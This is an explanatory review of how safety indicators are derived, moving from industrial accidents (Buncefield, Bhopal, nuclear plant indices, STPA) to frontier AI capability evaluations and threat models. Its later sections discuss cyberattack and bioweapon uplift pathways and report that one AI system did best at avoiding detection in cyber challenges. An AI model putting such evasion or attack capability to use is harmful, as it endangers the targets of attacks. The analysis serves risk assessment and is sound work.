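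The gauge and the switch shared no parts, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same overworked managers were responsible for both. In 2004 the site had used Tank 912 for about three months after discovering that its previous switch was broken. CCPS and EI say that underfunding and late maintenance can weaken many barriers at once, and Buncefield shows how hard these problems are to see on a diagram of equipment.

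The explosion that night probably began with a spark from the firewater pump, which started as designed when someone pressed the fire alarm. A bow-tie diagram would show this pump as a mitigation barrier, and a test in which it started promptly would count as a good result. As with the heart drugs in the CAST trial, the model would have included the pump's intended effect and omitted the dangerous one.

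### From equipment failures to core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts the whole calculation into numbers with its Mitigating System Performance Index, which covers the systems meant to keep a fault at a nuclear plant from damaging the reactor core. For boiling-water reactors, the NRC lists emergency power, two kinds of system that keep the core cool if normal cooling is lost, residual heat removal, and cooling water. Plants report their data every three months, following the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

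NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index* defines the index as the total change in a simplified estimate of core damage frequency when equipment availability and reliability differ from a baseline. A draft by NEI (2002) defines unavailability as the share of the reactor's operating hours in the previous 12 quarters during which maintenance or testing kept the equipment from doing its job. Unreliability is the chance that the equipment will fail when the plant needs it.

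Each system usually has several parallel sets of equipment, called trains. NRC's *Methodologies for Computing the Unavailability Index, the Unreliability Index* gives a formula for the effect of each train's unavailability, which amounts to this:

change in core damage frequency = CDF × (FV / U) × (actual unavailability − baseline unavailability)

In the plant's risk model, CDF is the core damage frequency and U is the train's unavailability. FV, the Fussell–Vesely importance, is the share of CDF that comes from accidents in which the train is unavailable.

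As an invented example, suppose the model gives a core damage frequency of 0.00002 a year, and 2 per cent of this, or 0.0000004 a year, comes from accidents that happen while a certain emergency generator is out for maintenance. The model's baseline is that the generator is out 1 per cent of the time. If it is actually out 3 per cent of the time, the contribution from these accidents triples to 0.0000012 a year, an increase of 0.0000008. The formula gives the same result: 0.00002 × (0.02 / 0.01) × (0.03 − 0.01).

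The NRC adds up these changes for all the trains in a system, does a similar calculation for unreliability, and gives the total a colour. A total of up to one in a million (0.000001) a year is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. The generator alone would leave its system green. If unreliability added another 0.0000005, the total would be 0.0000013 and the system would turn white. NEI explains that the thresholds show when the NRC may need to change its inspections or take other action.

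This is the bow-tie's reasoning with very little left to judgement. A day of maintenance on a vital pump counts for more than a day on a less important one, and the risk model determines how much more. But an error in the risk model goes straight into the index, and the NRC acknowledges that there are things the index can't assess. It leaves four kinds of problem to its inspectors:

- several components failing at the same time
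- failures with a common cause
- conditions that normal tests cannot discover
- failures of components that are not active.

The shared gauge on the petrol tank would be a common cause of failure, and the missing padlock at Buncefield was a condition that the normal test did not detect. So even with the most exact indicator of this kind, people still need to look for the failures that contributed most to the accident.

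According to the NRC, its staff began reviewing the oversight process in 2025, starting with the performance indicators. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (NRC, 2026) reports a March 2026 vote for changes that, together with changes from 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, will cut baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC justifies the cuts by saying that plants have performed better since the process began in 2000. That may well be true, but unless the cuts fall on inspections that found little, the NRC will rely more on its indicators to detect problems that it knows they can miss.

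### Weights from Norway

A company or regulator that wants one overall figure has to decide how much weight to give each indicator. HSE gives the example of a plant where staff competence has a weight of three, permits for dangerous work a weight of two, and four other controls a weight of one each. These weights are a matter of judgement, whereas the NRC calculates its weights from a risk model.

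Havtil does something in between. Its combined indicator of major-accident risk starts from near misses, such as gas leaks and ships on a collision course with a platform. Each type of event is weighted by its potential to kill people, and the weighted total is adjusted for the amount of activity offshore. Suppose, using invented figures, that a large gas leak would cause 0.05 deaths on average and a small one 0.001. One large leak would then count as much as 50 small ones, so a year with fewer leaks could still have a worse score.

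The weights summarise a causal model, since each one depends on what would happen after the near miss. Analysts must derive them from risk analyses and expert judgement. A fixed weight assumes that the barriers on the right-hand side of the bow-tie stay about as good as they were when the weight was set. If shutdown valves deteriorated across the industry, each leak would become more dangerous, but the combined indicator would not rise unless someone changed the weights. Havtil also collects barrier test results, which analysts need to read alongside the combined indicator.

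### Are accidents really chains of events?

Critics of the bow-tie often object that real accidents do not move along a line from left to right. *Identifying safety indicators for safety performance measurement using a system engineering approach* (2019) faults traditional ways of deriving indicators for treating accidents as linear chains and ignoring complex interactions. Nancy Leveson, who developed the systems-theoretic model STAMP, makes a similar criticism.

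CCPS and EI reply that people read too much into the shape of the diagram. The barriers act in sequence, but the processes that weaken them can be arbitrarily complex. They see no reason why a team could not base a bow-tie on a non-linear analysis, including Leveson's. They argue that the diagram shows what needs to go right.

This defence is fair for the drawing but less convincing for the arithmetic. The calculation for the petrol tank assumes 0.1 demands a year on the barriers, because operators normally stop a delivery in time. At Buncefield, the supervisors relied on the alarms to control the filling. They had little information about two of the three pipelines, and they did not know that the flow in one of them rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. When operators wait for the alarm, every delivery puts a demand on it, so 50 deliveries a year create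 50 demands instead of 0.1. The same independent barriers would then allow an overflow every 20 years.

In this case, having an alarm changed how people worked, which put far more demands on the alarm. Tests of the alarm and the trip would show nothing unusual. An engineer can put the new demand rate into the fault tree, but only after noticing that people have changed their habits. A bow-tie therefore supports the stability claim least. A site could partly make up for this by counting how often the alarms go off.

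### Training, staffing and management

Many of the causes of Buncefield were organisational, including long shifts, poor handovers and a casual relationship with the contractor. These are hard to place on a bow-tie. Some engineers use "barrier" only for physical things and classify training and maintenance as "management delivery systems", activities that keep the barriers in good condition.

*Developing Leading Safety Indicators for Occupational Safety Based on the Bow-Tie Method* (Van Nunen, Swuste and colleagues, 2019) derives indicators from safety barriers at a Belgian factory where people were having accidents with pallet movers, small motorised vehicles for moving goods. The study used national accident data, 127 safety notifications from the factory and interviews with staff. In one pathway, liquid leaks from worn valves on containers, and a pallet mover skids on the wet floor. One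 barrier is removing leaking containers, which operator training supports. Possible targets were fewer than 5 per cent of containers leaking and all operators trained.

The number of leaking containers is obviously connected to skidding. The link is less certain for the training figure, because van Nunen and colleagues point out that a high figure is worth little if the content of the training is poor. But training affects many pathways at once, so improving it could prevent more accidents than fixing valves. They don't estimate how many, and the diagram doesn't provide an estimate either.

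Schmitz (2021), in *Preventing major hazard accidents through barrier performance monitoring*, developed indicators for technical barriers at a Dutch ammonia producer and identified nine organisational factors that a company could assess through audits. But he found it hard to say how bad an organisational factor had to be before managers should act, because its influence on accidents was difficult to determine. Bow-ties can therefore include organisational factors, but mostly without quantifying their influence.

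### How solid are the indicators in use?

Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, compared the indicators companies use with the main theories of how accidents happen. They concluded that the relation between many of these indicators and accident processes is questionable at best. They doubted, for instance, that a company can learn much about its most important accident pathways from the number of safety briefings. Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues (2016), in *Process safety indicators, a review of literature*, had already found no "silver bullet".

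Their criticism applies most strongly to indicators that companies choose without a model. An indicator from a bow-tie at least has a stated place on a pathway, where someone can dispute it. Swuste and colleagues count the bow-tie's management delivery systems among the few useful starting points that the theories offer. But they note that if the bow-tie is right, leading and lagging indicators should be logically connected, because pathways run from left to right, and nobody had yet demonstrated this connection. Like Kilskar and Øien, they found little empirical research, so it remains unclear whether the indicators would pass a test.

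Schmitz claims only that his barrier indicators show a change from the normal situation, not an absolute level of risk. The petrol tank example suggests that this limit is sensible. An engineer who doesn't know about the shared gauge will think that a fivefold rise in failed trip tests means five times as many overflows, when the true increase is about two thirds. The engineer overestimates the increase but is right that the risk has risen, which is enough to justify repairing the trip. An indicator of change would not have been enough at Buncefield, where a test could leave the switch disabled without changing the indicator.

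Schmitz also applied his method to the Texas City explosion and concluded that his indicators would have made it foreseeable. But he already knew how the explosion had happened, and he recommends testing the method on future accidents.

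## How do systems-theoretic models derive indicators from safety assumptions?

Testing the alarms at Buncefield would not have revealed that supervisors had come to rely on them to control the filling of the tanks. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) argues that most major accidents develop in a similar way, as conflicting goals lead people to relax safeguards over time. One example is the chemical plant at Bhopal, India, which released a cloud of toxic gas in 1984. The plant was losing money, and staff had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool. They had also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match the higher storage temperature, so the alarm could have passed every test and still given no early warning.

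Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposes writing down the assumptions that make a system safe and looking for signs that they are no longer true. To find these assumptions, she uses an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and a hazard analysis method based on it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

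Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to switch them off at landing. Sensors on the legs detected landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about these signals, but the software requirements did not include them. A false signal caused the software to shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, software and engines had all met their specifications.

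In another case, a rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device also disabled the company's cars when they were on a moving ferry, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks removed them. Each component would have passed its tests in both cases, so indicators based on component failures would have given no warning.

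In STAMP, an accident is a failure of control, which happens when nothing adequately enforces a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A broken component is one of several possible causes. The controller that enforces a constraint may be a person, a computer program or an organisation. It acts on the system, gets feedback about the result, and relies on a process model, its picture of the system's current state. Many accidents happen because this picture is wrong. At Texas City, for example, the tower had no sensor above its maximum fill level that could have corrected the operators' picture.

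Controllers usually have controllers of their own. Managers supervise operators, and regulators supervise companies. An analyst can therefore ask the same questions about a manager's decisions as about a valve.

### STPA at a waterworks

Ioannis Dokas applied STPA to the chlorination system of a waterworks in Cork that serves 120,000 people. He did the work for Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and described the results in the EPA's *Supporting the Concept of Early Warning Analysis* (2014). The analysis has four main steps.

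1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is that people fall ill from drinking the water. The hazard, a state of the system that can lead to this loss, is that the chlorination process cannot disinfect the water.
2. Draw the control structure. A supply unit regulates the pressure of the chlorine gas, and an injector adds the gas to the water. A sensor measures how much chlorine remains in the water and sends the reading back to the supply unit. A manager watches the reading and the gas pressure, and can change the pressure by hand.
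3. Identify unsafe control actions. The right gas pressure may be missing altogether, or the pressure may be wrong. It may also come too early, too late or out of sequence, or stop too soon.
4. Work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The sensor may be dirty, for instance, or the manager may lack training.

One of the flaws Dokas lists is a misplaced sensor. The supply unit raises the gas pressure when the sensor reads below 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre and lowers it when the sensor reads above 1.2. If the sensor sits where the chlorine is unusually concentrated, it could read 1.3 when most of the water contains only 0.3. The supply unit would then lower the pressure, as designed. The manager has instructions to step in if the chlorine reading and the pressure are both low, but he would do nothing because the reading is high. The water would be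 unsafe even though the sensor and supply unit worked correctly and the manager followed his instructions.

The manager is meant to catch the supply unit's mistakes, but both depend on the same sensor, as the alarms at Buncefield depended on one gauge. This shared dependence is easier to notice in a diagram that shows feedback than in a bow-tie diagram.

### An indicator is a warning about an assumption

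The design of the waterworks assumes that the sensor's reading represents the water as a whole. Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that such an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak, and that someone needs to act to prevent an accident. At Cork, the sign could be a spot check whose result differs from the sensor's reading. This kind of indicator directly addresses the stability claim.

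She took some of the terminology from a planning method that RAND, a research organisation, developed mainly for the US Army. It distinguishes four things that people can do about an assumption:

- **Shaping actions** keep the assumption true. Engineers could mount the sensor where the chlorine has mixed thoroughly.
- **Hedging actions** prepare for the possibility that it will fail. The waterworks could keep a second instrument to check the sensor against.
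- **Signposts** are changes that designers identify in advance as a reason to review the safeguards. Rebuilding the tank would be one, because it could alter how the water flows past the sensor.
- **Assumption checking** means monitoring the system in operation and asking whether the assumptions still hold. It can reveal changes that nobody planned.

For every indicator, Leveson wants a record of:

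- the assumption or assumptions behind it
- how people will check it
- when they will check it
- what they will do if the assumption has failed.

Somebody must also be responsible for the check and for acting on the result. Leveson suggests that this may need to be an independent organisation, because project managers face conflicting pressures. She wants people to decide on the response in advance because they easily explain away bad news. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit found that many of the safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, and noted most of the practices that led directly to the accident. The company did not make sure that these problems were fixed.

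### The aircraft collision-avoidance system

TCAS II is a device that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells the pilots to climb or descend. Leveson documented the assumptions behind its design while taking part in its certification. The designers assumed that commercial aircraft would fly at no more than 600 knots, so two of them could approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed that there would be at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, a density they thought traffic might reach by 1990 and would not exceed for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on that density. If traffic exceeds it, engineers need to redo the calculations, even if no aircraft have come close to colliding.

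Other assumptions are about what people do. The device can't display an aircraft without a working transponder (the radio equipment that identifies it and reports its altitude), so somebody has to make sure that every aircraft has one. Pilots can also switch off the instructions to climb or descend, because these could distract them during take-off. The designers assumed that pilots would do this only during take-off or on the final approach to parallel runways. The switch creates a new hazard, because pilots who use it at other times won't get the instructions, so its use needs checking too.

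In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS and the air traffic controller had given conflicting instructions, and the safety of the system depended on three assumptions about this situation:

- Two controllers would be on duty. The Swiss control centre had been breaking this rule at night for a while.
- Airlines would train pilots to follow TCAS whenever it conflicted with the controller. The airline involved had not done so for a long time, and apparently nobody was making sure that it did.
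- Pilots would in fact follow TCAS. Nobody had ever checked.

An auditor could have discovered the problems with staffing and training without waiting for a near miss. However, Leveson picked out these three assumptions knowing how the Überlingen collision happened, and her list for TCAS contains many others that had no part in it. An auditor working through the whole list beforehand might not have seen how much these problems mattered.

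### Slow approvals at NASA

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority to keep safety decisions separate from cost and schedule concerns. The chief engineer was responsible for technical standards, and engineers who wanted an exception to a requirement needed approval from one of the chief engineer's delegates.

The arrangement assumes that engineers submit their decisions for review. Leveson found that this assumption could fail if reviews took so long that engineers started to work around them. She therefore suggests using an increase in the time the authority takes to review and approve requests as the indicator. Someone collects the figures, and a significant increase leads to an investigation of the cause and changes to the organisation to reduce the time.

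This indicator is cheap, hard to misread and available long before anything goes wrong with a spacecraft. But it can miss a closely related risk on Leveson's list, that exceptions become routine and reviewers approve designs without checking that they meet the safety requirements. Approval times would then fall, and the indicator would look better as the reviews got worse. Managers who wanted to improve the figure could encourage this, which is the kind of manipulation Hopkins warned about. The authority would need a second indicator, such as the share of requests that reviewers turn down.

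All the risks on this part of the list had contributed to the loss of Columbia, which makes them credible. But the analysts already knew about that accident, so finding these risks again was not much of a test of their method.

### Could it fail, or how likely is it to fail?

Many risk assessment methods estimate early on how likely each hazard is and may drop those that seem too unlikely. Leveson says she has investigated many accidents in which the hazard had been dismissed this way and nothing protected against it. She also cites published probabilities that turned out to be far too low, such as the one for battery failures on the Boeing 787. She proposes assessing vulnerability instead, which means asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. If it could, the assumption stays under consideration.

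Leveson's argument is partly psychological. People with no past record to go by tend to judge an event unlikely if they can't easily think of how it might happen. She therefore wants analysts to work out the causal scenarios before they judge anything, which is sensible whether or not they go on to estimate a probability.

The approach still relies partly on likelihood. Leveson is willing to ignore the risk of a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is physically possible but has never happened. She concedes that one could reasonably see plausibility as a stand-in for likelihood, but argues that sorting assumptions into possible and impossible leaves less room for error than assigning one of them a probability of 0.00000035.

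Leveson's method doesn't weight assumptions by how likely they are to fail. It classes both an assumption that fails every month and one that might fail once in a century as vulnerable, but anyone with a limited budget needs to tell them apart. The list can also get long. An analysis of NASA's technical authority with an early version of the method produced 250 potential risks. Leveson replies that before the loss of Columbia, the shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, and none of them helped to predict it. That is a weak argument for tracking 250 risks, even with better metrics, but most of the risks could be left to shaping and hedging actions without continual monitoring, which makes the list more manageable.

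Leveson prioritizes indicators by the severity of the hazards they relate to. This works well when the hazards differ in severity, since a sign of a possible mid-air collision should come before a sign of a minor delay. It doesn't help when many indicators relate to the same hazard. At Cork, every warning sign on the list concerned the failure to disinfect the water, so ranking by severity would have left them all tied.

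By contrast, the NRC's index for nuclear plants has exact weights but known gaps in what it covers. An organisation could use STPA to choose the indicators and a risk model to weight them where there are enough data. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has developed a method for digital systems in nuclear plants that combines STPA with fault trees.

### What the staff at Cork accepted

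Dokas used the Cork case to try out EWaSAP (Early Warning Sign Analysis based on the STPA), which adds steps for finding warning signs. For each flaw, the analyst describes what to monitor and which observations would reveal the flaw. The analyst also asks who outside the organisation might notice a problem. In this case, the waterworks told nearby residents what to do if their tap water tasted or smelled unusual.

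The analysis produced 43 warning signs. Six were already in the plant's safety management system, and most of these would show on an instrument, such as a low chlorine reading. The 37 new ones included a missing calibration certificate, an inexperienced installer and the amount of extra time the manager had worked. The manager and staff judged 14 signs important enough to add to the system, based on their potential impact on water treatment.

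These figures are less impressive than they first appear, partly because the list repeats some signs. An overdue six-monthly test appears twice and a blank display three times. The EPA report describes all 43 signs as "validated", but the validation was a meeting at which the manager and staff discussed them. The report's reason is that the staff already used all the signs tacitly in their everyday work. If so, the new signs were already in use and had just not been written down. Writing them down is still worthwhile, since experienced staff eventually leave, but the study didn't follow the plant to see whether the signs appeared before chlorination problems. The study is evidence that people who know the plant find the signs reasonable, which supports the measurement and connection claims a little. It provides almost no evidence about coverage, because the staff were judging the signs on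 the list and not looking for missing ones.

The same project tested a web-based system for reporting warnings at another waterworks, in County Limerick. Indicators do little good if nobody wants to record them, and use of the system declined after the first weeks. Users suggested rewards for reporting. Some of the experts involved wondered whether a court could use the recorded warnings after a disease outbreak, which might make people more cautious about using the system.

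### Comparisons with older methods

If STPA finds more of the ways an accident can happen than older methods do, indicators derived from it should cover more of them too. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more. In some cases, they say, analysts studied a system without knowing about an accident it had already had, and only STPA found the cause. Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, so it matters how these comparisons were done.

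Japan's space agency compared STPA with an existing fault tree analysis of an unmanned spacecraft. Using STPA, the agency found every hazard in the fault tree and some others. The measure of success was the number of hazards found, which favours the method that produces the longer list and doesn't show how many of the extra hazards, if any, were important.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US electricity industry, compared several methods using a real event at a nuclear plant. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes the work as a blind study of which methods could identify the accident. The event involved a turbine-driven pump that injects cooling water into the reactor, and no component had failed. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, a presentation to the NRC, reported that STPA had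 identified the problem. The analysis included an unsafe command to open the turbine's valve further when the turbine was already going too fast, and listed a late signal to enable the controller as one possible cause.

This is the best evidence for STPA's coverage, because the analysts could not work backwards from the event. But success meant only that the real event was among the scenarios they had listed. That one unsafe command had more than a dozen possible causes, and a plant that wanted indicators would have had to choose which to monitor. A single event is also a small sample. EPRI concluded from its research that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital systems in nuclear plants.

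Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, studied whether a regulator's staff could learn STPA. Fifty-nine people from the NRC took part in seminars and workshops. They used STPA to find real control-system design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Most of the other findings are participants' opinions, such as that STPA would be a suitable complement to the NRC's existing work. Thomas led this study too, though it also cites research independent of STPA's developers that found the method more effective for some kinds of hazard.

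The NRC staff were concerned about a possible application in which a company leaves out diverse backup equipment and argues that the system is safe because STPA has identified all the significant hazards, which is a coverage claim. The staff pointed out that the result depends on the analysts' competence, and that the NRC had no specific criteria for judging either that competence or the results. They asked for experience on a real project. NRC researchers have since applied STPA to a nuclear facility as a case study, the subject of a talk by Gutierrez and Cook (2024), *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility*.

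### STPA for frontier AI

The companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable AI models, have published safety frameworks. These define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company must take extra precautions. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observed that the companies did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. He tried STPA and found that it could identify causal factors that an unstructured analysis might miss. He recommends using it alongside capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures, or to check how much of the risk they cover.

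The indicators that follow from this approach are mostly about the company. Suppose a developer releases a model only after its safety staff have tested it. In STPA's terms, the release is a control action and the test results are feedback. The release could be unsafe because it happens before the tests are finished, or because engineers have changed the model since the tests. Even an accurate capability test would reveal neither problem. The developer assumes that the people who approve the release have complete and current results, so two possible indicators are the share of releases approved with tests unfinished and the number of changes made after the last test.

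Mylius also suggests that language models could do a larger share of a systematic analysis, leaving less work for human experts. But easier analysis will probably produce longer lists, and ranking by severity won't shorten them much if most scenarios end in the same catastrophe. EPRI was able to run a blind test of STPA against a real event at a nuclear plant. Analysts can't do that for an AI catastrophe that has never occurred, but they could run a similar test on smaller AI incidents.

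## How do threat models turn an AI capability test into evidence of risk?

Companies that develop frontier AI test their systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These capability evaluations are the main risk indicators in the companies' safety frameworks. A typical evaluation scores a system on a set of tasks. Because there have been no AI catastrophes to compare scores with, a score is evidence of risk only when combined with a threat model. A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by which steps and with which capabilities.

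*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk in itself. Harm follows only if somebody uses the capability to cause it and the target's defences fail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likewise classes capabilities as hazards, because people can use the same ability for medical research or to make a weapon. In a bow-tie diagram, the capability would be the hazard, as petrol in a tank would be.

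### Failing a test and passing it

Suppose a certain harm takes four steps, and the people who might attempt it can usually manage all but one. A developer tests whether its AI system can get them past that step.

If the system fails at the hardest step, people are about as unlikely to complete the pathway as they were before, because help with the three easier steps still leaves them stuck. One test of the right step can therefore justify a conclusion about the whole pathway, which is much of the appeal of capability evaluations. But this holds only if the step is necessary, the test is no harder than the real task, and the testers got the best performance the system is capable of. Even then, the conclusion doesn't extend to other pathways.

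The developer learns less from a pass than from a failure. The risk rises only if people can also complete the other steps, some of them want to, and they can get the system to help. A pass is also weak evidence of risk if the step was already easy.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Let the chances of completing the four steps be 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of completing all four is

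0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03.

If AI raises the chance of success at the second step from 0.2 to 0.6, the total chance triples to 0.09. Perfect help with the second step would raise the total to 0.15, while perfect help with the third would raise it only to 0.05. The developer should therefore test the second step most carefully.

However, Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to rise together. If AI raised each of the four chances by a fifth, to 0.6, 0.24, 0.72 and 0.6, the overall risk would double to about 0.062, although none of the four tests would show a dramatic change.

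### What frameworks and laws require

Some developers use this kind of reasoning in their safety frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if it can identify a causal pathway from that capability to severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework starts from the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so.

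Identifying a pathway is much less work than modelling it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They hold that a company should justify each threshold with a risk model that shows why the planned safeguards will keep the risk acceptable once a system reaches the threshold. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for risk identification, which includes modelling how risks lead to harm, was 16 per cent. A company that matched the best score on every risk identification criterion would have reached only 47 per cent.

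The companies scored especially badly on two criteria that matter for a causal justification. Most scored near zero on committing to look for risks they did not already know about, so there is little support for their claims about coverage. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and without that definition it is hard to say which test score is too high.

These marks are harsh partly because the standard is demanding. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the work that produced the criteria, and the group belongs to SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk modelling. The scores also measure what companies have put in writing, and some may do more in practice.

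Stelling and colleagues found framework revisions that had weakened commitments without a clear justification. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web mentions in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026). Changes like this affect how a company will respond to a bad test result, and Leveson would have people decide that response in advance.

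The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk modelling, which, according to Chin, it defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a systemic risk from a model could materialise. The systemic risks it lists are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Code avoids the term "threat modelling" because that term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin adds that the term implies a threat actor, and some AI risks don't have a clear one.

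Companies that sign the Code must use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define these and that there is no consensus on what they are. Signatories must describe pathways, but they have a lot of freedom in how thoroughly they do so. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million if a company violates its own. The fines give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but may also discourage them from making precise ones.

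### What a test report should state

People outside a company can judge its causal argument only if the company publishes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, a developer should state which capability each test measures and which threat model it informs, including the type of actor, the kind of misuse and the AI capabilities that would enable it. For full marks, the developer must also explain why the test measures that capability and mention any major differences between the test and the real world. Meeting these requirements means stating the measurement claim and part of the connection claim.

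STREAM also asks which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary multiple-choice test on solving laboratory problems, where human novices score 60 per cent. Doing well on the test is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that the system lacks the capability. A score of 60 per cent or more would be only minor evidence of the capability and would call for further testing.

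An easy test is thus most informative when the system fails it, which happens less often as AI improves. Developers can switch to harder tests, but failing a hard test is weaker evidence that the capability is missing, even though passing it is stronger evidence that the capability is there. A company whose systems pass all the easy tests can no longer make the simplest argument for safety and has to look at the rest of the pathway.

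STREAM's 28 criteria include reporting how the testers tried to bring out the system's abilities, what would falsify the company's conclusions, and whether anyone notably disagreed with them. A company can leave out hazardous details if an independent body confirms having seen them. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a poor test and an implausible threat model, as long as it gave readers enough information to recognize those flaws.

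### Finding the expensive steps

Choosing the right step to test requires some idea of which steps are hard. To identify them, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examined the resources an attacker needs for each phase of a cyberattack in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, selected seven typical kinds of attack, and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.

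Ten of Google's security experts then estimated the cost of repeating thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 or later. For each phase of an attack, they estimated how many days a Google cyber expert of median skill would need without AI, and what else the attacker would have to pay for. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars and called any phase that made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost a bottleneck.

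Preparing the tools for the attack took 36 per cent of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases. Reconnaissance took 19 per cent and was a bottleneck in seven. Installing the tools on the target's system took only 3 per cent and was a bottleneck in two. If AI eliminated the resources needed for preparation, an attacker with a fixed budget could carry out about 56 per cent more attacks. Eliminating those needed for installation would allow only about 3 per cent more. A test of an AI system's ability to prepare tools is therefore a more useful risk indicator than a test of its ability to install them.

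This is a sensible way to choose tests, but the averages can depend heavily on a single attack. The average cost of the final phase was $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds attack included and $16,500 without it. The estimates also assume an attacker with the skills of a Google expert. A phase that takes such an expert an afternoon could be impossible for a beginner, yet it would not appear as a bottleneck. Finding out whether AI helps beginners therefore requires a separate analysis, which is one reason for STREAM's requirement that developers name the type of actor.

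Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. That score from early 2025 is out of date, but the pattern of results is still instructive. The system did best at avoiding detection, where it succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for exploiting vulnerabilities. Most evaluations at the time concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities, where this system was weakest, and did little to test avoiding detection.

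### From a test score to an estimate of harm

Costs show which steps matter, but not how much harm to expect. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, present SaferAI's method for estimating this, which has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario down into quantities that an expert can estimate.
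3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI.
4. For each quantity, choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as the indicator.
5. Ask experts how the quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could do tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by computer simulation.

In a misuse scenario, the expected harm per year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

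The chance of success comes from the steps of the attack. For a path with k steps, all of them necessary, it is

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of completing one step. If there are K independent paths to the same harm, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ), with one factor for each of the K paths.

This is the logic of AND and OR gates in a fault tree. The calculation for the four-step harm used the first formula.

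The number of attackers matters as much as their success rate. Suppose that ten people each make two attempts a year at the four-step harm, and each attempt has a 0.03 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 2 × 0.03 = 0.6 a year, or 1.8 if AI raises the chance of success to 0.09. If the prospect of AI help also attracts ten more people, the figure doubles to 3.6. A capability test can't measure how many people AI will attract, so someone has to estimate it.

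The fifth step connects a test score to risk. Experts consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can do more than nine times out of ten, and estimate how likely an attacker with access to that system is to complete a given step of the attack. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. There is hardly any data linking benchmark scores to real attacks, so the connection claim depends on the experts' judgement.

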